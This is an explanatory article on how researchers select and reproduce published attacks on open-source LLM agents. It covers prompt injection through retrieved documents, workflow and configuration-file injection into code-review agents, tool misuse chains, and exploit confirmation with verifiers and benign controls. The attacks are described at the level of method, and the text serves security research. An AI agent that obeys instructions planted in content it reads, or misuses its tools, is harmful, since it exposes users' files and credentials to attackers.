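# Reproducing known attacks against open-source LLM agent software

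## What is an open-source LLM agent, and which attacks on it are on public record?

A large language model (LLM) by itself only produces text. An LLM agent is software in which an LLM chooses actions and carries them out through tools such as a shell, a browser, a file system or an API (an interface through which one program calls another). Many widely used agents are open source, so anyone can read the code, install an old version and run it on a spare machine. Since 2023, researchers, users and bounty hunters have reported attacks on these agents in papers, in vulnerability databases and on the projects' own issue pages. A smaller group of researchers reruns these attacks to learn whether each flaw is real, how often the attack succeeds and how far it extends. Strictly speaking, a reproduction is a rerun on the same software version under the same conditions.

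### One request, step by step

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an agent as a model plus a harness. The harness is the code around the model. It builds the prompts, runs the tools, keeps track of state and enforces permissions. It calls the model, known as the backbone model, to decide what to do. The backbone model often runs on another company's servers.

Suppose a user asks an agent to read the reports in a project folder and save a summary. The harness first assembles a prompt from the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), a list of the available tools and the user's request, and sends it to the backbone model. The model replies with text that names a tool and fills in its arguments, such as a request to open the first report. This reply is only text, so the harness parses it, checks it against any permissions the operator has set, runs the tool and appends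 the result (the contents of the report) to the prompt. It then calls the model again, and the loop continues until the model returns a final answer or the harness reaches a limit on steps or cost.

Untrusted content enters with the tool result. The developer wrote the system prompt and the user wrote the request, but the report may come from anyone, as may a web page, an email or a comment on a bug tracker. The model receives all of it as one stretch of text. Untrusted content can also enter some agents in other ways. OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that connects a model to messaging platforms and to the user's own machine, loads third-party instruction files called skills at the start of a session. Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu (2026) point out in *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* that OpenClaw treats these files as a trusted source.

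Harnesses differ a great deal in size and behaviour. Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Engineering*, read the source code of eleven coding agents in their July 2026 releases, which range from about 100 lines to a million. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) cites a test of 50 programming tasks in which one model, the since superseded Claude Opus 4.5, scored 2% in one harness (about one task) and 12% in another (about six). Those counts are too small to rank the two harnesses, and the test measured ability, not security. Still, the difference is a good reason to tie any security result to a specific pairing of model and harness.

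### Frameworks, applications, tool servers and workflows

An agent framework, such as LangChain or AutoGen, is a library that developers use to build agents. A finished application, such as OpenClaw or the coding assistant Aider, comes ready to run with its harness included. A defect in a framework can spread to every product that imports it, but none of the eleven coding agents that Barbaste and colleagues examined imports a general-purpose framework. The distinction between frameworks and applications is also becoming less clear because some harnesses can now be used as libraries.

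A tool server is a separate program that offers tools to any agent that connects to it, usually through a standard called the Model Context Protocol. Eight of those eleven agents support this protocol. Different people often write the server and the agent, and each group can wrongly assume that the other's code checks the inputs.

A project on the code-hosting site GitHub can set up an automated workflow that runs an agent, with no user involved, whenever someone opens an issue or proposes a change to the code (a pull request). The agent might label the issue, review the change or edit files. *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes how this puts an outsider's text into the prompt of an agent that acts with the project's own permissions. These workflows are no longer rare. From a September 2026 search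 of GitHub, *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) reports roughly 30,300 workflow files that refer to Anthropic's agent, 2,200 that refer to OpenAI's and 1,600 that refer to Google's.

### Prompt injection, tool misuse and ordinary flaws

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. In 2022, Perez and Ribeiro showed that a malicious user could type input that diverted applications built on GPT-3 from their purpose or made them disclose their hidden instructions. In *Not what you've signed up for* (2023), Greshake, Endres and colleagues showed that an attacker could instead plant instructions in content that an application was likely to retrieve. They demonstrated this on Microsoft's Bing Chat (then running on GPT-4), code-completion tools and test applications of their own. They argued that retrieval blurs the line between data and instructions,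 so that reading an untrusted page becomes something like running an untrusted program.

The US standards institute, NIST (2025), distinguishes the two forms of prompt injection by what the attacker controls. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the system's primary user and supplies instructions meant to override the developer's. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker controls a resource, such as a document or web page, that the model processes while it works, so the user may be the victim.

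Tool misuse means that an agent uses a tool it has legitimate access to for a purpose its user or operator did not authorise, such as emailing a private file to a stranger. Injection can cause tool misuse, so one incident can be both. But an injection that only produces a false summary doesn't involve tool misuse, and an agent can misuse a tool without any attacker if it misreads an honest request.

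Agents add a new way to reach software flaws that predate language models. Path traversal, for example, lets an input direct a file operation outside its permitted folder. Command injection lets an input run as a command, and server-side request forgery makes a server fetch an address the attacker chooses. Ordinary flaws in LLM software can also be triggered without any model output. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (Ma, Rong and colleagues, 2026) describes a crafted model file that could execute code as soon as a popular library loaded it.

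*AgentXploit* (Liang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) sketches an example of an attack that depends on both the model's behavior and a coding error. An agent retrieves a document that an attacker controls and passes the contents to the model, which then chooses a file tool. The tool should work only inside one folder, but its author forgot to check the path. The attack reaches a file outside the folder only if the model treats a sentence in the document as an instruction and requests the file operation, and the tool accepts a path it should have refused. If the model doesn't follow the sentence, the coding error is still there, but this document doesn't trigger it. If the tool did check the path, the request would fail even when the model followed the sentence.

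This is why inspecting only the model or only the code around it reveals little about an agent's security. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026) observe in *AgentLens* that a harmless-looking model output can still lead to an insecure operation, while surrounding code can block a harmful one. Liang and colleagues add that where the attacker's input enters and what goes wrong afterwards are independent questions. An input that arrives indirectly, through a document, may exploit the model's decision or a coding error, and so may an input sent straight to the agent's interface. Only 13 of the 72 public vulnerabilities they collected from 12 open-source agent projects involve indirect input.

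### How the public record works

A security advisory is a public record of a vulnerability and the software versions it affects. Many advisories include a CVE identifier, a catalogue number that everyone can use to refer to one flaw in one product. They usually also include a class from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a community-developed list of kinds of weakness. A class such as CWE-22, path traversal, covers thousands of flaws in unrelated products.

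Prompt injection has had its own weakness class, MITRE's *CWE-1427*, since November 2024. The class covers products that build prompts from outside data in a way that leaves the model unable to distinguish the data from the developer's directives. It is of limited use for counting attacks, for two reasons. First, MITRE notes that a different class may fit when the prompt draws on third-party sources that should not have been trusted, which may be the case in indirect injection. Second, MITRE's examples include chains in which prompt injection leads to server-side request forgery or arbitrary code execution, and whoever files the record can reasonably label it with either weakness. GCVE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, a page in a public vulnerability database, lists only 19 vulnerabilities under the class, the newest from August 2026. Maintainers also disagree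 over whether prompt injection counts as a vulnerability at all.

Besides advisories, public sources include Reddit discussions and GitHub issues. *Then there is prompt injection, a malicious email,* (2026) draws on those about OpenClaw, which describe misconfigurations and failures in everyday use that controlled evaluations often leave out.

### What 295 advisories contain

*LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest look at the advisory record. It reports a search of the GitHub Advisory Database for entries published between January 2025 and January 2026 that mention general LLM terms, model vendors, agent frameworks, the Model Context Protocol or retrieval software. The search returned 295 advisories affecting 133 packages.

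A package can match a keyword without being LLM software, so the researchers read the documentation of all 133 packages. They judged 84 to be LLM software, meaning that the package would lose its purpose without LLM support. These 84 had 226 advisories. Another 16, with 34 advisories, were general tools, such as vector databases, that are often used in LLM systems. The remaining 33 packages, with 35 advisories, had no essential connection to LLMs.

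Shifat and colleagues found no new kind of coding error specific to LLM software. The 295 advisories span 99 CWE classes, and the most common ones are familiar from web applications. Code injection occurs 24 times, and command injection and unsafe deserialization (running code hidden in a data file) occur 22 times each.

They then drew 100 advisories at random from the 260 in the first two groups, and two of the authors independently labelled each one with the risk categories of OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance. An advisory could receive several labels. Before the two settled their differences, their agreement was 0.76 on Cohen's kappa and 0.95 on Gwet's AC1. Both measures correct for chance agreement, and 1 means perfect agreement. Kappa tends to fall when most categories do not apply to most advisories, which probably explains much of the gap between the two scores.

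| OWASP category | Meaning | Advisories out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Supply chain | Compromised models, data, tools or dependencies | 44 |
| Excessive agency | Too much autonomy or permission for the model | 20 |
| Prompt injection | Input that manipulates the model beyond intended controls | 18 |
| Sensitive information disclosure | Exposure of private or confidential data | 17 |
| Unbounded consumption | Use that exhausts resources or money | 17 |
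| Improper output handling | Unsafe use of model output without checks | 12 |
| Data and model poisoning | Tampering with training or retrieval data | 7 |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | Flaws in the handling of stored text representations | 1 |

The two remaining OWASP categories, system prompt leakage and misinformation, did not occur in the sample. With 100 drawn from 260, the larger shares have a margin of error of six to eight percentage points. Supply chain is clearly the most common category, but the margin is too wide to tell whether excessive agency or prompt injection is more common.

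The supply-chain label behind the 44% figure covered everything from command injection in third-party integrations to services that lacked a login, and it could apply to almost any flaw in a package that other software depends on. The figure does not mean that attackers had tampered with 44 packages. The sample also includes programs that only run models and are not agents, such as vLLM and Ollama.

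Of the 18 prompt-injection advisories, 13 combined an injection with unchecked output, excess permission or both, as in the example of the document and the file tool. Ten of the 18 also carried the label for improper output handling, 10 carried the label for excessive agency, and 7 carried both. Shifat and colleagues trace one such chain in a tool server, where the attacker's text influenced the arguments of a tool call and the system passed them, unconstrained, to a component that executes commands.

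### Why the model's part goes missing

An advisory has fields for the package, affected versions, severity, fix and CWE class, but not for whether a model was involved. Shifat and colleagues had to work that out by reading documentation and attack descriptions by hand. One of their examples is a flaw in spacy-llm, a language-processing package. Its label, "code injection", is correct but omits that the flaw was reached through prompt templates and model-generated content. The format is also better suited to flaws that a maintainer can fix with a new release, such as a missing path check, than to a model's tendency to follow instructions in a document, which can't be traced to a faulty line or corrected by a new version.

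Ma and colleagues applied a stricter test, counting a vulnerability only if exploiting it must involve a model. They gathered 2,888 vulnerabilities in 230 open-source components on the target list of huntr, a bug-bounty platform for AI software, and five researchers traced the attack paths by hand. Only 41 vulnerabilities met the test. In 27 of them, the model wrote code or a database query that the software then ran. In 7, it selected a tool or filled in the tool's arguments, and in the other 7, the software displayed or parsed the model's output unsafely. The researchers excluded unclear cases, which lowers the count. By their count, an earlier dataset of 1,229 vulnerabilities contained 11 of this kind.

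Advisories for OpenClaw, a single finished agent, show a similar pattern. Suwansathit and colleagues sorted the 470 filed between 31 January and 15 April 2026 by the component at fault. The layer that connects OpenClaw's parts accounted for 121 and the adapters for messaging platforms for 119. Only 11, or 2.3%, concerned the text that the model processes. Because the advisories are sorted by where the defect was, an injection that ended in a faulty tool would be counted under the tool.

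Academic papers, by contrast, focus mostly on attacks on the model's input. Hossain, Hossain and Ansari (2026), in *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models*, reviewed 85 papers from 2023 to 2025 and placed 66% of them under prompt injection, jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's restrictions) and similar input attacks. Tool misuse, code injection and escapes from isolation together made up 4.7%. Someone who reads only papers will therefore see agents mainly as models that can be tricked and miss the flaws in their server code, which advisories emphasize. Explaining the document example requires considering both.

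### Reported, reproduced, transferable, common

"This agent is vulnerable to prompt injection" can express four different claims, and the evidence for one does not carry over to the next.

The weakest kind of public record is a report of an attack, which may not contain enough information to go further. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026) started from 602 OpenClaw advisories published through mid-May 2026. It had to drop 130 because it could not recover the code change that fixed the flaw, which it needed to locate the vulnerable source code.

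An attack has been reproduced only if someone has run it against the affected version and confirmed the harm. Liang and colleagues treat even a carefully documented attack path as a hypothesis until a verifier, a check outside the agent, finds that the specified damage occurred. Many suspected attacks are never confirmed. When Lv and colleagues had an automated system search five popular coding agents, it proposed about 70 attack paths, all with supporting evidence in the code, and confirmed 44 vulnerabilities by triggering them. These paths were new suspicions rather than published advisories, so the ratio is not a reproduction rate.

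A further claim is that an attack transfers, meaning that it also works on a different model, harness, platform or version. NIST uses the word more narrowly, for attacks that affect models other than the one they were found on. Isbarov and colleagues studied attacks in which a proposed code change includes a configuration file that the reviewing agent loads as trusted instructions. Two of these attacks transferred between platforms, working on GitLab and Hugging Face as well as on GitHub.

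Estimating how common an attack is requires knowing how many systems were examined. Wang and colleagues scanned 13,392 agent workflows from 10,792 repositories, flagged 519 possible injection flaws and confirmed 496 as exploitable under their assumptions about the attacker, or about 37 for every thousand workflows. That rate applies to GitHub workflows of this type, not to desktop assistants. The count of 30,300 workflow files that mention Anthropic's agent measures how many projects might be exposed, not how many are exploitable. An attack's share of published advisories doesn't show how common it is either, because that share depends on where people have looked. For example, a single coordinated audit produced the first 73 of OpenClaw's 470 advisories.

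## How do researchers choose which repositories to test?

GitHub hosts far more agent projects than any research team could install and attack, so every study needs a rule for choosing among them. Some researchers start from published vulnerabilities. Others pick the most popular agents, count which agents people deploy, or scan thousands of repositories for a risky pattern in the code. Many studies combine these rules. Each rule excludes different software, and an attack's success rate applies only to the software selected. All of these rules exclude closed products, whose code outsiders can't read and whose old versions they usually can't install.

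### Starting from published vulnerabilities

To build their benchmark, AgentXploit-Bench (September 2026), Liang and colleagues collected public CVE records and security issues from 2023 to 2025, used a language model to narrow the list, and checked every remaining case by hand against the vulnerable code and the running software. They kept a case only if it met three conditions. The flaw had to permit a concrete harm, such as command execution, unauthorised file access or data theft. The vulnerable version and its dependencies had to run without proprietary infrastructure. Finally, a verifier had to be able to check for the harm and always give the same verdict for the same outcome. This left 72 vulnerabilities from 12 projects.

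The conditions make the tests repeatable, but they also limit what can be tested. Requiring software that runs without proprietary infrastructure excludes agents tied to a private service, which may include many that businesses use. Requiring a deterministic check favours harms that leave a definite trace, such as a changed file or an outgoing network request. AgentXploit-Bench would have excluded, for example, the attacks that Isbarov and colleagues tested, which make a reviewing agent overlook a flaw in a proposed code change. Those attacks succeed when the agent gives no warning. No simple rule can detect that, so Isbarov and colleagues had a language model judge the reviews and then checked every verdict themselves.

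Before adding a case, Liang and colleagues also ran a known exploit against the software and kept the case only if the verifier could confirm the harm. Every case therefore reproduces by design, so the benchmark can't show what share of published attacks are real. It is meant to measure how well automated tools find and exploit confirmed flaws.

Lv and colleagues (November 2026) made a similar set of known vulnerabilities because they knew of no established benchmark for the five coding agents they wanted to audit. They searched public CVE records for OpenClaw and kept vulnerabilities that affect version 2026.3.8, that they could reproduce on Linux, and that have clear consequences, such as remote code execution. They removed duplicates with the same root cause, which left 20 vulnerabilities. Their auditing tool, running on Claude Opus 4.6, found 15 of them.

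Using one version lets researchers run all 20 cases on a single installation, but it excludes flaws fixed by that version or introduced after it. The Linux condition excludes flaws specific to macOS or Windows, which is a real gap for an assistant that runs on users' own machines. Lv and colleagues don't say how many records each filter removed.

Neither set can include flaws that nobody has documented. While testing their own auditing system, Liang and colleagues found eight vulnerabilities that were not in the benchmark, in four of the 12 projects it covers.

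### Choosing popular agents

Researchers looking for new flaws often start with the agents that could affect the most people. For their main audit, Lv and colleagues chose five open-source agents with more than 24,000 GitHub stars each: Aider (version 0.86.3), MetaGPT (1.0.0), Goose (1.29.1), Cline (3.51.0) and Roo-Code (3.51.1). A star is a public mark that any GitHub user can give a project. The five range from about 38,000 to 386,000 lines of code, but all are built for software development. Lv and colleagues caution that agents for other work may have different tools and risks.

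In *Make Agent Defeat Agent*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) chose 20 widely used open-source agents that offer a web service, since attackers can reach those more easily. Their testing tool, AgentFuzz, found 34 previously unknown vulnerabilities in 14 of the agents, 7 of which had more than 10,000 stars. *Autonomy Comes with Costs*, a study of attacks that exhaust an agent's resources, also tested 20 widely used open-source agents. It reports 36 new vulnerabilities in 16 of them, 15 of which had more than 10,000 stars. Neither study tested obscure agents for comparison, so these figures don't show that popular agents are less secure.

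Some studies set a much lower threshold. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (2026), which examines how developers check their agents, covers 157 projects that had at least 100 stars in May 2026. Each project also had to connect to a language model, include something to run or install, and let the model act, for instance through a shell or a browser. These criteria admit many projects that Lv and colleagues would have excluded, but they still leave out new and niche ones. The paper describes its selection as a fixed sample of popular agents, not a census.

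Popular projects also tend to reappear across studies. Lv and colleagues added Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, to one comparison because Liu and colleagues had already tested AgentFuzz on it. MetaGPT and OpenClaw appear in both Lv and colleagues' work and AgentXploit-Bench. Reusing a project makes it easier to compare two testing tools, but provides no information about the many projects that nobody has examined.

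### What a star count measures

Stars became the usual measure of popularity largely because GitHub shows few other signs of it. *Social Proof is in the Pudding* (2026) notes that the site doesn't readily display visit counts, and that few people "watch" a project because doing so signs them up for notifications. Some users star a project to show approval, and others to bookmark it. A star therefore shows only that someone was interested in the software at one moment, and they may never have installed it.

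Star counts are a reasonable but rough guide to use. *On the Popularity of GitHub Applications* (2015) ranked popular JavaScript libraries by their stars and by the number of other packages that depend on them. The Spearman correlation between the two rankings was 0.68, where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relationship. The correlation between stars and forks (copies of a project that other users make) was 0.55. With correlations of this size, many projects will still rank much higher or lower by stars than by use. The figures are also more than a decade old, and the comparison with dependent packages applies to libraries, whereas other software rarely imports a finished agent.

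Later evidence gives less support to stars as a measure of use. *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2024) cites several studies in which stars correlated only moderately with actual use. *Evolving Collaboration, Dependencies, and Use in the Rust Open Source Software Ecosystem* (2022) suggests that this is partly because a technical library working in the background may have many downloads and few stars. The tool servers and small libraries that agents rely on could easily have few stars despite wide use, and a defect in one of them can affect many agents.

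Stars can also be bought. He et al. searched GitHub's event data from July 2019 to December 2024 for accounts that starred one project and then became inactive, and for groups of accounts that repeatedly starred the same projects within short periods. They identified 6.0 million suspected fake stars and 18,617 repositories with fake-star campaigns. Most of the fake stars promoted short-lived repositories that spread malware, but AI and LLM projects were among the main beneficiaries of the rest. Sellers often offer stars in batches of 50 or 100, so a single purchase could lift a new project over a 100-star threshold. Reaching 24,000 stars would take 240 batches of 100, so fake stars matter more for studies with low thresholds.

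### Counting deployments

The number of projects that have set up an agent is a more direct measure of use. Isbarov and colleagues supported their choice of agents with September 2026 counts of GitHub workflow files for each agent, in which Anthropic's agent led by a wide margin. Wang and colleagues (May 2026) made similar counts for the reusable components, called actions, that workflows use to call a model or an agent. They also recorded each action's stars and the number of exploitable flaws they confirmed in workflows that use it.

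| Action | Stars | Workflows that use it | Confirmed flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| claude-code-action | 7,366 | 5,212 | 13 |
| run-gemini-cli | 1,963 | 244 | 31 |
| codex-action | 947 | 492 | 14 |
| claude-code-base-action | 804 | 227 | 20 |
| ai-inference | 471 | 795 | 393 |

Google's run-gemini-cli has four times as many stars as ai-inference but appears in fewer than a third as many workflows. An action from the company TestDriver had 5 stars but appeared in 300 workflows, more than Google's, so a 100-star threshold would have excluded it.

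Deployment counts depend heavily on how and when someone searches. Wang and colleagues found 5,212 workflows for Anthropic's main action after excluding forks. Isbarov and colleagues searched about four months later and found nearly six times as many. Growth probably explains part of the gap, and differences between the two queries may explain the rest, but the published figures aren't enough to separate the two effects.

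Projects also configure the same agent differently, which affects whether an attack would work. Wang and colleagues found 881 workflows in which an outsider's text could reach a model, and 362 of them effectively restricted who could trigger the model. Isbarov and colleagues tested the vendors' GitHub workflows and changed only Google's, switching the trigger to one that gives the agent access to the project's secrets when an outsider proposes a change. Google documents this option with a security warning. Nobody has reported how many of the files that mention Google's agent use it.

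Counts of public workflow files also leave out private repositories and every agent that people run on a desktop or a company server.

### Scanning for a risky pattern

Researchers can choose repositories by searching for a pattern that makes an attack possible, rather than picking projects by name. Wang and colleagues looked for workflows in which text from an outsider reaches a model's prompt. They began with 1,035 AI-related actions. They found 1,027 of these in GitHub's marketplace and the other 8, including OpenAI's codex-action, through keyword searches.

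They then searched GitHub for workflow files that call any of these actions. GitHub's code search cuts off long lists of results, so they split large queries by file size to recover more of them. The search returned 14,223 hits, from which they got the 13,392 workflows they scanned. A program traced how outside text could move through each workflow, and the researchers reviewed every flagged case by hand.

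Testing only the three actions with the most stars (claude-code-action, run-gemini-cli and codex-action) would have covered 58 of the 496 confirmed flaws. Workflows that use ai-inference account for 393, or 79%. This action sends a prompt to a model and returns the text, so it isn't an agent. The danger usually comes from later workflow steps that act on the text without checking it. The total therefore mostly reflects workflows that misuse model output, and only a small part of it concerns agents with their own tools.

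AgentFuzz uses a similar approach within a single repository. It first lists the chains of function calls that lead to a dangerous operation, such as running code or querying a database. It then writes requests in ordinary language that should make the agent follow one of those chains. It counts a vulnerability only if a predefined check confirms that the request triggered it.

Many matches do not lead to a working attack. When Lv and colleagues ran AgentFuzz on Aider, it listed 171 call chains. They excluded the chains that were outside Aider's normal workflow or gave an attacker no meaningful way in. AgentFuzz generated 30 test messages from the rest, and none reached a dangerous operation.

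A scan can reach obscure projects that a popularity rule would miss, but it finds only the flaws that fit its pattern. To estimate what their scanner had overlooked, Wang and colleagues sampled 400 warnings that four other tools had raised and theirs had not. They found 13 real flaws, which their scanner had missed mainly because of gaps in its descriptions of particular actions and in its analysis of scripts.

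### When one project dominates the set

The selection also determines how much each project contributes to an average. In AgentXploit-Bench, GPT_Academic, an assistant for academic reading and writing, supplies 22 of the 72 cases. OpenClaw supplies 10, AgentScope 9, LangChain and LobeChat 8 each, and LlamaIndex 4. The other six projects supply one to three each.

Liang and colleagues ran their auditing system three times, with gpt-5.1-codex as the backbone model. In the first run, it succeeded on 19 of the 22 GPT_Academic cases (86.4%) and on 24 of the other 50 (48.0%). That makes 43 of 72, or 59.7%. Because the two rates are so far apart, the overall figure depends on the mix. If GPT_Academic makes up a share *w* of the set, then:

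overall rate = *w* × 86.4% + (1 − *w*) × 48.0%

GPT_Academic supplied 30.6% of the cases, and its rate of 86.4%, combined with 48.0% for the remaining cases, gives an overall rate of 59.7%. If it had supplied only 10% of the cases and neither rate had changed, the overall rate would have been 0.10 × 86.4% + 0.90 × 48.0%, or about 52%. The result would have been almost eight percentage points lower, even though the auditing system was equally capable.

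The mix of repositories has much less effect on the comparison with a rival system. OpenAI's coding agent Codex, using the same backbone model, succeeded on 14 of the 22 GPT_Academic cases and 14 of the other 50, or 38.9% overall. If GPT_Academic made up 10% of the cases, Codex's rate would fall to about 32%, but the gap between the two systems would only shrink from 20.8 points to about 20. The benchmark is therefore stronger evidence of which system performed better than of what share of agent flaws either would find elsewhere.

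The 10% share is only an illustration, and no one knows the right share. GPT_Academic may have so many cases because its code contains more flaws, more people have examined it, or its flaws are easier to reproduce. Five of the eight extra vulnerabilities that Liang and colleagues found were also in GPT_Academic. This suggests that its code contains many flaws, although the system examined that project more often than any other.

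Large scans can have the same problem. Of the 519 workflows that Wang and colleagues flagged, 93 (about 18%) had reused an outdated version of one GitHub template. All 93 are exposed, but they repeat a single mistake, so they aren't independent examples of how developers go wrong.

Researchers can show an imbalance by reporting the largest project separately, as Liang and colleagues did. They can also limit it in advance by capping the number of cases from each project. Liang and colleagues took at most three per project for a follow-up experiment with 20 cases. Such a cap stops one project from dominating the average, but it doesn't make the cases a random sample.

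### What a paper should report about its selection

A paper should give the date of its search and the exact query, because star counts and search results change quickly. Wang and colleagues set a good example by describing the marketplace category, the form of the search, the exclusion of forks and how they handled cut-off results. Someone else could repeat the search later and see how much had changed.

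Papers need to describe exclusions in the same detail. *Beyond Predefined Sinks* (2026) introduces a set of 67 agent repositories and reports leaving out duplicates, mirrors, trivial examples and projects unsuited to reproducible source-code analysis. It also states that the choice of repositories did not depend on what its own analysis tool found in them. Otherwise, researchers could, even unintentionally, keep the projects on which their tool does well. Liang and colleagues took a similar precaution in a small side experiment by choosing seven cases before measuring anything, based on which software they could run.

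Researchers need to give the version of each project they tested as well as its name, since a flaw may exist in one release but not in the next. *Beyond Predefined Sinks* specifies a commit, an identifier for one exact state of the code, for each repository and publishes the full list in a machine-readable file. The files released with *Make Agent Defeat Agent* list the address and version of every application in its dataset.

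Papers should also report the cases that researchers dropped, whether because they would not run or for another reason. Otherwise, readers can't tell whether a set of 72 cases came from 80 candidates and is close to the public record, or came from 800 and contains only the few that were easiest to rebuild. The reasons for dropping cases can also be informative. Isbarov and colleagues describe an attack that worked in all five runs when they launched it from the project owner's account. GitHub never started the agent when they tried the attack from an outsider's account, so they left it out of their results and explained why.

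## How is a documented attack rebuilt and confirmed?

Once researchers have chosen a case, they install the vulnerable software, carry out the attack and check whether it caused the reported harm. A mistake at any stage can produce a misleading result. For example, an attack may fail only because the tester installed a version that already had the fix, or appear to succeed because the test ran against a simplified copy of the software. Most steps in the workflow exist to rule out such mistakes.

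To return to the earlier example of the document and the file tool, suppose an advisory reports that one release of an agent, after reading an attacker's document, will open a file outside the folder it should stay in.

### Reading the record and finding the right version

Public records rarely contain enough to rebuild an attack. *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits* (Ullah, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2025) points out that advisories exist mainly to tell administrators which software to update. Advisories often omit the vulnerable code, the setup and a working exploit. Researchers look for the missing details in linked bug reports and in the patch, which shows which code the maintainers changed.

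Ullah and colleagues measured how much each source of information helps in reproducing a vulnerability. They built CVE-GENIE, a system of several LLM agents that installs the vulnerable software and writes an exploit and a check for it. They then removed parts of the record for 15 vulnerabilities that the system had consistently reproduced from the full record. It reproduced 11 of the 15 without the security advisory, 10 without the patch, and 9 with only the short description. The sample is too small to show whether the advisory or the patch matters more, but losing either one made reproduction harder.

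Vulnerability records can also be wrong or incomplete. Lotfi, Katsis and Bertino (2025), in *Automated Vulnerability Validation and Verification*, tried to reproduce 102 known vulnerabilities, mainly with GPT-4o. According to one record, a Full HD recording of 346 frames was enough to trigger a flaw in TensorFlow, a machine-learning library. A test based on that figure failed, and the public example linked from the record used 519 frames. A flaw in libcurl, a data-transfer library, exists only in builds that use a component specific to Apple's systems. The record's summary left this out, and the team could not confirm the flaw in its containers.

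Version numbers can be misleading too. When Lotfi and colleagues tested a flaw in Sudo, a tool that grants administrator rights, their exploit failed on Debian 11's copy because Debian had already added the fix to a version that looked old enough to be vulnerable. They had to build a vulnerable release from the original source. Ullah and colleagues found that LLM agents repeatedly installed a package's latest release when they needed an older, vulnerable one. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) avoided such mistakes in *LLM Agents for Automated Web Vulnerability Reproduction*, a study of 80 web vulnerabilities, by retrieving each project's code exactly as it was before the fix.

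### Pinning, isolation and dummy data

The right release can still behave differently if the software around it changes. Researchers therefore use a pinned environment, a test setup that fixes the software, its dependencies and its configuration to recorded versions. *ExploitBench* (2026), a benchmark of known flaws in open-source software, fixes the operating-system image by its digital fingerprint and takes system packages from a dated archive. It also fixes the source code and its listed dependencies to the date of the experiment. Two earlier benchmarks had trouble rebuilding their environments because dependencies had changed. AgentXploit-Bench also fixes the attacker's interface, the time limit and the verifier, but a backbone model on another company's servers can still change.

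Researchers then isolate the installation, usually in containers (sealed-off software environments) or virtual machines. This keeps the exploit away from other people's systems and stops leftovers from one attempt from affecting the next. Ullah and colleagues describe a setup that failed because an agent had altered a system setting, but worked when they restarted from a clean environment.

If an AI agent reproduces the attack, isolation must also keep it from seeing the answers. *VEX-Bench* (2026) tests whether agents can judge if a known flaw in a dependency is exploitable. Its designers keep the correct answers and grading files outside the agent's container and delete the project's version history, which could reveal the answer.

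Dummy data and credentials ensure that a successful attack leaks nothing of value. They also make the result easier to interpret, because there is no innocent explanation for a random string planted in a protected file appearing in the agent's outgoing traffic. Liang and colleagues describe a flaw in AutoGPT 0.4.2 that can send the user's configured GitHub credentials to a server the attacker chooses, and a fake credential is enough to demonstrate it.

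### Defining the harm in advance

Before auditing any agent, Lv and colleagues wrote down what would count as a violation for each category of vulnerability. They checked each run against those conditions, and security experts then reviewed the findings. Without a definition written in advance, a researcher who sees an agent do something odd can decide afterwards that it was a violation.

In the document example, the harm might be that the attacker receives the contents of a marked file outside the folder. A reply stating that the agent opened the file would not confirm this, since a model can generate that text without calling any tool.

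The evidence needed to confirm an attack depends on the flaw. *ReproBench* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) requires a crash for a memory overflow and a visible side effect for command injection. To confirm a login bypass, a tester has to compare what the software allows with and without a login.

The definition also limits what a confirmed result means. One of the flaws that Lv and colleagues confirmed in Aider has a public CVE record for server-side request forgery, and they describe the behaviour as attempted requests to an internal address. This shows that the agent tried to cross a boundary, which is a weaker finding than showing that data was stolen.

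### Checking the test itself

After installing the software and defining the harm, researchers run a known exploit once. If it fails, the setup or the verifier may be broken, and later failures would not be evidence about the attack. Liang and colleagues used this check to admit cases to AgentXploit-Bench. They repeated it for a side experiment in which they renamed functions and moved files in 20 of the cases, using each altered copy only if it started properly and the known exploit still worked.

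A benign run repeats the same task without the attacker's input. If the agent opens the outside file after reading a harmless document, the attacker's instructions weren't the cause. This control matters most when the harm is a matter of degree. *LoopTrap* (2026) studies attacks that keep an agent working after it should have stopped, and some tasks take many steps anyway. It therefore runs each task with and without the attack and calculates

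step amplification = steps taken under attack ÷ steps taken in the benign run

and averages the result over tasks. An agent that needs 10 steps normally and 30 under attack has a factor of 3. The count of 30 alone would not reveal whether the attack had any effect.

In seven cases, Liang and colleagues sent three harmless requests before the attack and three after it, and all of the requests succeeded. This indicates that the attacks did not immediately break the functions tested, although three requests cover very little of what an agent does.

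Where a fix exists, researchers can also run the attack on the patched version. If the attack still works, it is probably exploiting something other than the reported flaw, or the fix is incomplete. Lotfi and colleagues in effect ran this test by accident when their Sudo exploit failed on the patched copy and worked on the vulnerable one. The two copies also came from different releases, so the comparison did not isolate the fix. Many prompt injections have no patched version to test, so the benign run is the main control.

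### Who decides whether the attack worked?

In AgentXploit-Bench, a verifier determines whether the attack worked. It may check for a changed file or database entry, an outgoing request, or the side effect of a command. Liang and colleagues also restrict what each part of the test can do. Their auditing system, AgentXploit, has two agents: the analyzer, which searches the code for possible attack paths, and the exploiter, which tries them.

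| Permission | Analyzer | Exploiter | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect the project's code | Yes | Yes | No |
| Send attacker-controlled input | No | Yes | No |
| Read the target's protected data | No | No | When needed |
| Decide whether the attack succeeded | No | No | Yes |

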